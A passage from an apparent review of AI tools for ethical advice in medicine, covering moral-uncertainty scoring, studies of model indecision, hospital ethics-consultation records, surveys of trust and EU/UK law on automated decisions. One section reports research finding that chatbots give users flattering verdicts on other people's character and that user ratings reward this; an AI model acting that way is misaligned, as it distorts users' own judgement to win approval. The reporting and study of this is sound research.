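| | Survival first (0.6) | Refusals first (0.4) | Expected value |
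|---|---|---|---|
| **A: ventilate** | 10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| **B: withhold** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ventilating her is right according to the more likely theory, but a grave wrong according to the other. When the tool weighs each theory's values by its credence, withholding ventilation has the higher expected value. The tool could therefore accurately report "Ventilate: 60%" as the probability that ventilating is right, and still recommend against it. With these values, ventilating would have the higher expected value only if the credence in the first theory exceeded two thirds.

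People readily accept this reasoning about ordinary risks. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure that a gun isn't loaded still shouldn't point it at anyone. The reasoning is more contentious here because the two theories have no common unit, and neither determines how its numbers compare with the other's. If the second theory's −20 were −10, ventilating would have an expected value of +2. Some philosophers avoid the comparison by following whichever theory they find most likely, which would mean ventilating. Someone also has to choose the theories and set the credences. A tool might also handle some theories better than others. In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, *MOREBENCH* found that models reasoned better within Kantian and utilitarian ethics (about 65 per cent on average) than within virtue ethics (58 per cent).

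METHAD scores medical interventions on a scale from zero for opposing an intervention to one for favouring it. A score of 0.8 therefore expresses how strongly the program supports the intervention, though it is easily misread as 80 per cent confidence. A score of 0.5 could reflect high confidence that the considerations in a case are evenly balanced, while a score of 0.9 could be based on a directive that the program may have misread. The score also can't reflect any doubt about the developers' decision to leave out justice. A hospital would need a separate number to judge how reliable the score was.

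### Models that rarely hesitate

One honest response to a close moral question is to say that it is close. Dickerson and colleagues let participants and models flip a coin to decide which of two patients got a kidney, instead of choosing one themselves. People chose the coin flip fairly regularly across the pairs of patients. The models almost never did, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people did.

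Someone may choose a coin flip without any doubt, because they are certain that two patients have equal claims and think a lottery is fair. Dickerson and colleagues therefore also tried "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose these options. The last option is the most relevant to hospitals, because a tool that never requests more information won't prompt the doctor to get it, for example by phoning the family physician.

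The models' consistency is less clearly a fault in itself. Comparing 60 answers from one model with answers from many people confuses variation in one respondent's answers with variation between people, and a single careful person might also give the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so the system's answers should reflect the range of views among the people it serves. That is reasonable to ask of a tool that recommends decisions for a whole population. A tool that advises one doctor could meet the demand more simply by telling the doctor that people are divided.

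The models were least reliable as a guide to public opinion in choices designed to divide people, where such a warning would matter most. In these cases, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had turned down. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. Some models followed a single rule throughout. The two DeepSeek models, for example, always preferred the younger patient, regardless of how ill that patient was or how much they drank.

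Training can make a model express indecision, but it is harder to make it do so in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who sometimes chose to flip a coin. Before training, none of the models chose the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. A doctor using such a tool would therefore learn little from its indecision about whether a case was hard.

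The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on simplified cases that ignored medical compatibility and waiting-list rules. Current models may express indecision more often, but the results for the trained models show why that alone wouldn't be an improvement.

### How people read confidence

Even when a tool gives a well-defined confidence score, other signals can affect how much users trust its answers. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that the wording and length of a language model's explanation can raise people's confidence in its answer. A model can produce a long, assured explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so length and assured wording are poor signs of reliability. A developer who tuned a tool to do well on *MOREBENCH*'s uncorrected score would have an incentive to make its reasoning trails longer, and users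 might then trust its verdicts more even if the verdicts were no better.

A percentage can do similar damage. A doctor who reads "confidence: 85%" will probably take it to mean that the recommendation is right 85 times in 100, which no developer can test for a moral verdict. A plain statement of what the number measures would be more useful, such as "12 of 15 ethicists endorsed this option in a similar case" or "the answer changed in 3 of 20 rewordings". It would be better still if the tool gave separate figures for the factual questions within the decision. It might give a 90 per cent probability that antibiotics will clear the infection, but only a 60 per cent probability that the woman would have accepted a week on a ventilator. Developers can check both kinds of estimate against what happens to patients and what patients say, and the lower figure would give the doctor a reason to first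 call someone who knows the woman's wishes.

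## Records of use and surveys

Many hospitals have an ethics consultation service, a committee or a single consultant that staff, patients and relatives can call when they are unsure what is right or disagree about it. Some services recommend a decision, while others help the people involved reach their own, and the builders of ethics tools face the same choice. Unlike the experiments, the services' records show what doctors ask for in real cases.

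### Facilitation and consultation

In the consultation model, the ethicist examines the case and recommends a course of action, much as a cardiologist does when a colleague calls them in. Supporters say this fits the way doctors already work and gives each patient the best chance of a good outcome. In the facilitation model, the ethicist brings the parties together and helps them find their own solution within widely accepted ethical principles. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, an influential professional body, favours facilitation but allows recommendations in some situations.

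Critics of recommendations doubt that ethicists have the expertise to give them, much as Byrnes and Robinson doubt a program's authority. They also object that a recommendation tends to mark someone as the loser when people are already in conflict. If an ethicist recommended ventilating the woman with pneumonia, a nurse who had argued for honouring her directive might feel overruled rather than persuaded.

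A facilitator asks questions, makes people answer one another and notices when someone has gone quiet. A list of considerations can't do any of this, so facilitation isn't quite the human equivalent of a tool that only gives reasons. The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed would be closer to facilitation.

*Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) mentions a useful distinction between two kinds of recommendation. Some concern the content of the decision, such as "withhold further resuscitation measures". Others concern the process, such as contacting a patient's absent child to learn more about the patient's preferences. An ethics tool could make either kind. A process recommendation such as "Phone her family physician before you decide" tells the doctor exactly what to do next but leaves the moral question to him. That advice might be well grounded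 even if nobody knew how reliable the tool's moral verdicts were.

### When doctors asked for a recommendation

The ethics service at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, offers both facilitation and recommendations. It always starts with facilitation, in which one or two committee members lead one or more meetings. If the discussion doesn't settle the matter, the people who asked for help can request a recommendation, usually given at a further meeting with three to five members. The service can also make a recommendation unasked if a group settles on something clearly unethical.

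Schmitz and colleagues analysed all 243 consultations between September 2008 and December 2019. The service gave a recommendation in 131 (56 per cent) of the 236 consultations for which this was recorded, always at the request of the people involved. It never had to step in because a group had chosen something the service considered indefensible.

| Consultation | Share that ended in a recommendation |
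|---|---|
| **A physician requested it** | 62% (120 of 194) |
| **Someone else requested it** | 26% (11 of 42) |
| **No relatives attended** | 72% |
| **Relatives attended** | 47% |
| **Ward without ethics rounds** | 63% (92 of 145) |
| **Ward with ethics rounds** | 43% (39 of 91) |

Urgency made no significant difference to whether a consultation ended in a recommendation, even though staff in a hurry might want a verdict and about half of the requests needed a response within 24 hours. Whether the patient had a living will made no significant difference either. Just under half of the consultations that involved a personal conflict ended in a recommendation, compared with more than 60 per cent of the others. Schmitz and colleagues had thought that people in dispute might want a neutral party to say who was right, which would have made recommendations more common.

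Physicians may ask for recommendations because every other specialist they call gives them. Most members of the Aachen committee were clinicians, and all its chairs were physicians, which may have strengthened this expectation. When relatives attend, the doctor needs their agreement as well as an answer, and a discussion is more likely to produce agreement. These explanations are hard to separate because Schmitz and colleagues compared one factor at a time. For example, relatives who request a consultation presumably tend to attend it, so the first two comparisons in the table may partly reflect the same thing.

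The figures for ethics rounds are relevant to Vallor's worry about deskilling. In these rounds, an intensive care team regularly discusses the ethical side of each patient's treatment, usually with an ethicist present. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the rounds make staff more competent and more willing to rely on their own judgement, so they need less advice. If so, a tool might also be able to build up its users' judgement. But the intensive care teams had asked for the rounds, so they may have been keener on discussing ethics to begin with. The neurology and paediatric clinics, which had no rounds, also have patients who raise different problems.

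The records come from a single hospital, where the same ethicist was the first contact for every request and physicians made 81 per cent of the requests, so its practices may not be typical. The records also don't show whether anyone followed a recommendation, or whether the doctors who received one weighed it or simply obeyed.

Still, the Aachen records count against offering only one design. A service that never gave recommendations would have disappointed people in more than half of these cases, and one that always did would have imposed a verdict on groups that could manage without it. Timing also matters, because people in Aachen usually asked for a recommendation after discussing the case, whereas a chatbot user can ask for one in the first message.

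### Moral verdicts in Claude conversations

Records of chatbot use cover far more people than hospital files do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, leading them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or getting them to act against their values.

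Language models did the reading, in three stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with little bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 also described what the user and the chatbot had done, and a program grouped similar descriptions. This let the researchers study patterns of behaviour without reading private conversations.

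Sharma and colleagues call the risk to value judgements "value judgment distortion potential". A conversation is rated "none" if the chatbot helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. The rating is "mild" if users occasionally ask for the chatbot's opinion but keep the final say, "moderate" if the chatbot becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" if users systematically hand their moral judgement over to it.

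According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the severe form appeared in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each of the three kinds of risk. These rates are low partly because most people weren't asking about anything moral. Software development alone made up about 40 per cent of conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of risk. Nobody has reported how often people who bring a moral question to Claude let it decide, which is the figure that would matter most here.

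Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements. Users typically asked "am I wrong?" or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the chatbot answered with a verdict on someone's character, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told them to leave. Users asked for such verdicts in nearly all of these conversations and rarely pushed back against them. The chatbot usually had only the user's account of the person it was judging, which is a poor basis for a verdict even without sycophancy.

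However, this result follows partly from how Sharma and colleagues selected the conversations. A conversation counted as moderate because the user regularly relied on the chatbot for value judgements, so almost everyone in the group had asked for some. Many users who pushed back would have been left out, because keeping one's authority is part of the description of a mild case. The finding describes heavy reliance and is weak evidence of how most people treat Claude's moral advice.

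The rating scale also favours one side of the philosophical dispute, since it places chatbots that offer perspectives at the safe end and those that give verdicts at the risky end. Sliwa's Tom and Sara, who sensibly ask for a verdict because they don't trust their own, might get a worse rating than a couple who ask for considerations and then pick the ones they like. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless. They speak of potential distortion because they often can't tell from a conversation what the user's own values were or what the user went on to do. In the main sample, they found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably been distorted. But they could detect one only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation, and people who have absorbed someone else's values may never notice.

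The automated ratings are another weakness. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels. It counts a rating of "moderate" as close enough when a person would have said "mild", and the researchers used the line between those two levels to choose which conversations to study further. Anthropic also used its own models to study its own product. Two of the four authors work there, and although the company published unflattering results, outsiders can't check the private conversations behind them. Sharma and colleagues did release their prompts and rating scales, so other developers could repeat the study on their own chatbots.

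The main limitation of logs is that they end when the user closes the window, so they don't show what the user does next. Someone who accepts Claude's verdict without objection might go on to end a relationship, or might talk to a friend and change their mind. A few users came back and described what they had done. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases show that following the advice can go badly, but not how often, because users who followed it happily or ignored it had less reason to return.

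Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. If developers train chatbots to please users, the chatbots could therefore become more likely to give verdicts. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement gave fewer thumbs up than average, so people may like a verdict when they receive it and regret it later. However, few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual.

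### What doctors say about predicting patients' wishes

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of how 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany would feel about such software. These doctors often treat people who can't speak for themselves. The questionnaire described a version of the Patient Preference Predictor that would draw on the medical record when there was no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes were largely unknown.

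The doctors were hesitant about the program but did not reject it, and they viewed human ethics support more favourably. Answering in their own words, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones. The most common fear, which 146 mentioned, was that the program would dehumanise these decisions. Another 55 feared over-reliance, especially among inexperienced colleagues, and 46 feared wrong predictions. One doctor expected that people would treat the program as responsible and stop thinking for themselves. Of those who answered, only three saw no new risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities.

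One doctor commented that ethics consultations are valuable because they make the team and the family pause, set aside the usual pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good. A quick prediction, even an accurate one, could deprive them of that pause. Another commenter pointed out that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability that disabled people find tolerable, so a program trained on healthy people's preferences might recommend too little treatment.

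Doctors who cared more about being able to explain the predictions were slightly less willing to accept the program (a correlation of −0.14). It isn't clear whether a good explanation would change their minds or whether they are more cautious about software in general.

The comparison with human ethics support wasn't quite fair to the program. Four fifths of the doctors worked in hospitals that offered ethics consultations, and 59 per cent of those doctors had used them, but the program was imaginary and they had only read a paragraph describing it. The survey also drew on members of an online panel for doctors, nearly 70 per cent of whom were men, so its percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole.

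### What people say before and after reading the advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave people actual advice to judge. They took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions, and had GPT-4 answer them too. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that people couldn't identify its answers by their style.

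In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy rated the two sources about equally useful without knowing which was which. When they had to choose, they chose GPT-4 57 per cent of the time overall. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were so few of them that this could be chance.

The main study divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read advice from both and chose the more useful piece, but only one of these groups knew who had written each.

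| What participants knew | Choices for the human |
|---|---|
| **The dilemma only** | 72.6% |
| **Both pieces of advice and their sources** | 53.2% |
| **Both pieces of advice, sources hidden** | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice from an AI makes people less averse to it. They may be right, but the first and second groups were asked different questions. A person can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human, because they want sympathy or someone who will take responsibility for the advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The comparison between the second and third groups avoids it, and suggests that learning the source lowers the AI's score by about seven percentage points.

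In four of the twenty dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. In these cases, the human expert had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's answer was more abstract. These dilemmas were also less emotional; one was about whether to move unattended beach gear. This hints that people prefer definite advice, at least when little is at stake, but Meincke and colleagues noticed the pattern only afterwards and in only four cases.

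According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, Appiah attributed the results to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training data. If he is right, people's approval is poor evidence of good moral advice, since an answer close to the average will seem sensible to most readers whether or not the average is correct. Terwiesch suggests instead asking chatbots how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would deal with a dilemma. That would give users competing arguments to weigh, but the study didn't test whether they would want them.

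### Choosing between an adviser's values and its verdict

People can agree with a recommendation and dislike the reasons for it, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to find out whether the recommendation or the reasons matter more. The 121 participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted, with replies from three AI advisers, and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

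In one dilemma, the user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. The table below shows roughly how the advisers replied to someone who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement. The last column gives each adviser's share of choices across all eight dilemmas.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares the user's values and the decision they favour** | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya you care | 31% |
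| **Shares only the decision** | Go to the party | Turning up is good for your reputation | 29% |
| **Shares only the values** | Stay at home | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The adviser that appealed to people's own values but recommended the opposite decision was therefore the most popular. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative they hadn't considered, in terms they can accept. If so, people would welcome a challenge to their decisions when it respects what they care about, which would appeal to anyone who worries about echo chambers.

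A simpler explanation, though, is that participants chose advisers who agreed with them. "Opposite" here means opposite to the decision that people's questionnaire scores favoured, and Park and colleagues didn't ask what they would actually have done. Somebody who values caring above achievement might still have stayed at home that evening. Suppose that participants went against their scores in 40 per cent of cases, and always chose an adviser that agreed with them, whatever its reasons. The one adviser that agreed with them in those cases would get the full 40 per cent, and the two that agreed in the remaining cases would get about 30 per cent each. The actual shares were almost exactly these, so the results are compatible both with people wanting a challenge and with people wanting agreement. Asking participants for their own decision before they saw the replies would have helped to distinguish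 the two.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three. They did so in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, in 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting questions covered the same six tasks, including answering an apology and screening job candidates, so the 26-point rise between them probably reflects the loss of control. The drafting question involved different situations, so it is harder to compare. People with stronger value preferences were more likely to refuse both consulting and drafting.

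In these tasks, participants no longer preferred the adviser that shared only the user's values, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants chose without seeing what the advisers would say, so they may have wanted one whose decisions they could predict. All three advisers recommended something in every dilemma, so the study can't show how many people would have preferred an adviser that only set out the considerations.

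### Stated wishes and recorded behaviour

People's stated views of AI advisers often seem at odds with how they respond to the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that they generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. The drone operators studied by Tolmeijer and colleagues did much the same. Distrust therefore doesn't reliably protect users from an ethics tool's mistakes.

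Some of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different people. The first Wharton group chose a human expert almost three quarters of the time, while many users in Claude's logs ask it for moral verdicts. But the logs include only people who asked Claude, even if most people would rather ask a human. Surveys are better than logs for estimating how many people want moral advice from an AI, though logs better show what its users ask for.

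The survey's choice also differs from the one people face in practice. Its hypothetical human expert is always available, but a person with a dilemma at three in the morning may have to choose between a chatbot and nobody. Someone who prefers a human expert could still consult a chatbot then. Similarly, the German doctors could value ethics consultations and still use a prediction program when no ethicist was on duty.

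The participants in Park and colleagues' study were much more willing to consult an AI than to let it act, but the boundary between the two can be hard to keep. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its reply word for word and returned for the next one. Each user still pressed send, so they could truthfully say they had only asked for advice. Similarly, if a hospital lets a tool recommend treatment but not order it, doctors could end up ordering whatever the tool recommends.

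Physicians in Aachen often wanted a recommendation from the ethics committee, while doctors in the German survey feared that a program would make their colleagues stop thinking. A doctor can hold both views, because an ethics committee has heard the case from the people involved and doctors can ask it what it meant. The Aachen figures therefore don't show that 62 per cent of physicians want recommendations from software.

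Neither the surveys nor the records measure evaluative use. A hospital could easily collect better evidence by adding three entries to its consultation form: what the doctor thought before asking for help, what the doctor checked after receiving the advice, and what the doctor finally decided. If doctors who received a recommendation changed their minds as often as those who took part in a facilitated discussion, but checked fewer facts before deciding, the hospital would have some reason to think the recommendation was replacing their own inquiry.

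## Court rulings, statutes and studies of blame

Some legal rights depend on whether a person or a machine made a decision. Courts have therefore had to consider what happens when a person formally decides but almost always follows the machine's suggestion. The same question arises at the hospital, although the relevant laws weren't written with ethics tools in mind and the leading cases are about loans, phone contracts and prison sentences.

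### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

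The hospital software that orders a ventilator by itself would fall under this article. The woman with pneumonia is delirious and can't consent, so the hospital would need a law that allowed the software to decide. If a doctor has to approve each order, the hospital can argue that a person decided. It is harder to say whether that argument should succeed when doctors approve nearly everything.

The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its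 method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

A German court asked whether calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 sets three conditions, and the Court found that SCHUFA's scores met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
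2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** A computer had produced the score from personal data.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The second step is the important one because once the score itself counts as the decision, a bank employee who looks at it afterwards can't make it any less automated. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

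The same reasoning could apply to a Patient Preference Predictor that an outside company runs for hospitals. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly covers predictions of someone's personal preferences. If doctors almost always withheld a treatment when the predicted probability of consent fell below some level, the prediction could count as the decision under Article 22, even though the program never recommended anything. The argument would be weaker if the hospital ran the program itself, because one organisation would hold all the information and couldn't pass the duty to explain to another.

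Drawing strongly on a score differs slightly from using it decisively. The Court relied on how often low scores led to refusals and did not ask what the bank's staff were thinking. Staff who examined every file carefully and agreed with the score would produce the same figures as staff who never opened one. This approach helps applicants, who would struggle to prove what a bank employee was thinking, but it could also cover a hospital whose doctors weigh good advice and usually accept it.

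Article 22 also protects people only from decisions that others make about them. A man who lets a chatbot decide whether he should leave his job therefore has no claim under it.

### What the explanation has to contain

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

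An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough to meet that standard. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex.

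The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result. An ethics tool could report, for example, that it would have recommended withholding ventilation if the directive had mentioned pneumonia. Baum and colleagues thought such information was not enough for their personnel manager. But a counterfactual is better suited to CK, who needed to know what to challenge, than to the manager, who had to decide whether he agreed with the system.

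A hospital that printed out a chatbot's reasoning trail could fail this standard if the trail was too long and technical for the patient to follow, or if it didn't reflect how the chatbot actually reached its answer. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the favourable score it had sent CK and the profiling behind the refusal. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The Court also found that an Austrian rule that generally put business secrets first was incompatible with the GDPR.

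This right applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If the doctor genuinely weighs the tool's advice and decides for himself, it is much less clear that his patient can use the GDPR to find out what the advice was based on.

### The test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than EU law does, provided that organisations tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps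 tighter restrictions on decisions that use health data.

The British test depends on what the person at the end of the process does, while the EU Court focused on the score. A British court could conclude that a human had decided if an employee had examined OQ's application properly and agreed with SCHUFA, and could conclude the opposite if the employee had simply clicked through. This test is closer to the distinction between evaluative and decisive use, but it requires evidence of what the employee did with the file, which a refusal rate doesn't show.

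American courts have faced the problem without a general data protection law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the program's developer kept its method secret.

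The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also couldn't be the determining factor in whether an offender could live safely in the community. Judges must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The scores must come with written warnings that, among other things, the method is secret and some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

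Wisconsin law therefore requires something like evaluative use, but the main check on it is the judge's own account. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but Krügel and colleagues found that people can underestimate how much ChatGPT's advice has influenced them. Even if a judge can find independent reasons for a sentence after reading the score, that doesn't show he would have found them persuasive beforehand.

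### How rarely clerks changed a profile

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, describes how staff interviewed each person at a computer while the program scored every piece of data from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2 per cent of people fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third. People in the third could apply for some assistance, but, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centres offered them little in practice.

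The government introduced the software as an advisory tool and let clerks accept or refuse each profile. Early statistics showed that they changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases.

It is hard to believe that clerks changed so few profiles only because the advice was good. If they had judged for themselves and agreed with the program 90 per cent of the time, they would have changed 10 per cent of profiles, about 17 times as many as they did. To reach the actual rate through independent judgement, they would have had to agree with a points system in 99.4 per cent of cases. They may have lacked time, or thought that disagreeing wasn't worth the trouble when the ministry wanted more standardised decisions.

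The override rate could also miss some disagreement, because it counts only clerks who let the program finish and then rejected its result. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 predetermined answers, so a clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could have chosen a different answer before the program calculated it.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems and how organisations use them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. For a hospital with a high-risk ethics tool, the most relevant ones would be these:

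| Duty | What the developer must do | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Logging** | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| **Transparency** | Supply instructions that cover the tool's capacities and limits | Follow them, and tell people when it uses certain tools in decisions about them |
| **Human oversight** | Enable staff to interpret, disregard, override and stop the tool | Assign competent, trained people who have the authority to do so |
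| **Automation bias** | Enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on output | Give them training and support |
| **Explanation** | None directly to the patient | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of certain decisions |

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* contains the duties on oversight and automation bias. It specifically mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so a tool that only listed considerations wouldn't be exempt. Staff must also be able to decide not to use the tool in a particular situation. The Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of the hospital's duties, including the rule on logs.

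People who know about automation bias can still be swayed by it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on developers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. They ask whether it should regulate that risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. The Polish clerks show why this matters, since they already had the power to refuse a profile. A developer might satisfy the awareness requirement with a training video, but the video would probably do little to reduce over-reliance in a hospital that gave its doctors ninety seconds per case.

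Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a doctor decides with the tool's help. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects its practical impact to be limited.

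### Which ethics tools would be high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. The analysis below applies the Act to hypothetical tools, and borderline cases would depend on the developer's declared purpose.

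| Use of the ethics tool | Likely classification | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| **Advising a manager which job applicants it would be fair to reject** | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| **Advising a public authority who should receive a benefit** | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| **Ranking patients in an emergency department** | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
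| **Recommending whether to ventilate a patient** | High-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| **Finding past cases for an ethics committee to discuss** | Probably not high-risk | None |
| **A general chatbot answering a private moral question** | Not high-risk | None |

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in a listed field is high-risk. The chatbot's developer would still have some duties, such as marking generated text so that machines can detect it. But a hospital that configured a general chatbot to rank emergency patients could take on the developer's duties itself, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

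The Act originally required Annex III systems to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems in regulated products a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 86 is not in the sections that the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies as postponed. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in those sections, so people will probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

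Even then, the woman with pneumonia may not benefit. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and a tool that recommends treatment would more likely count as high-risk under medical device law. A rejected job applicant could therefore demand an explanation, but a patient ventilated against her will could do so only if the GDPR or national medical law gave her that right.

### How jurors judge someone who overrides an AI

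Regulators want doctors to feel free to reject an AI's output, but doctors also have to think about what happens if they reject it and the patient comes to harm. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by a company that sells AI for reading scans, gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable:

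| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **The AI flagged it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |

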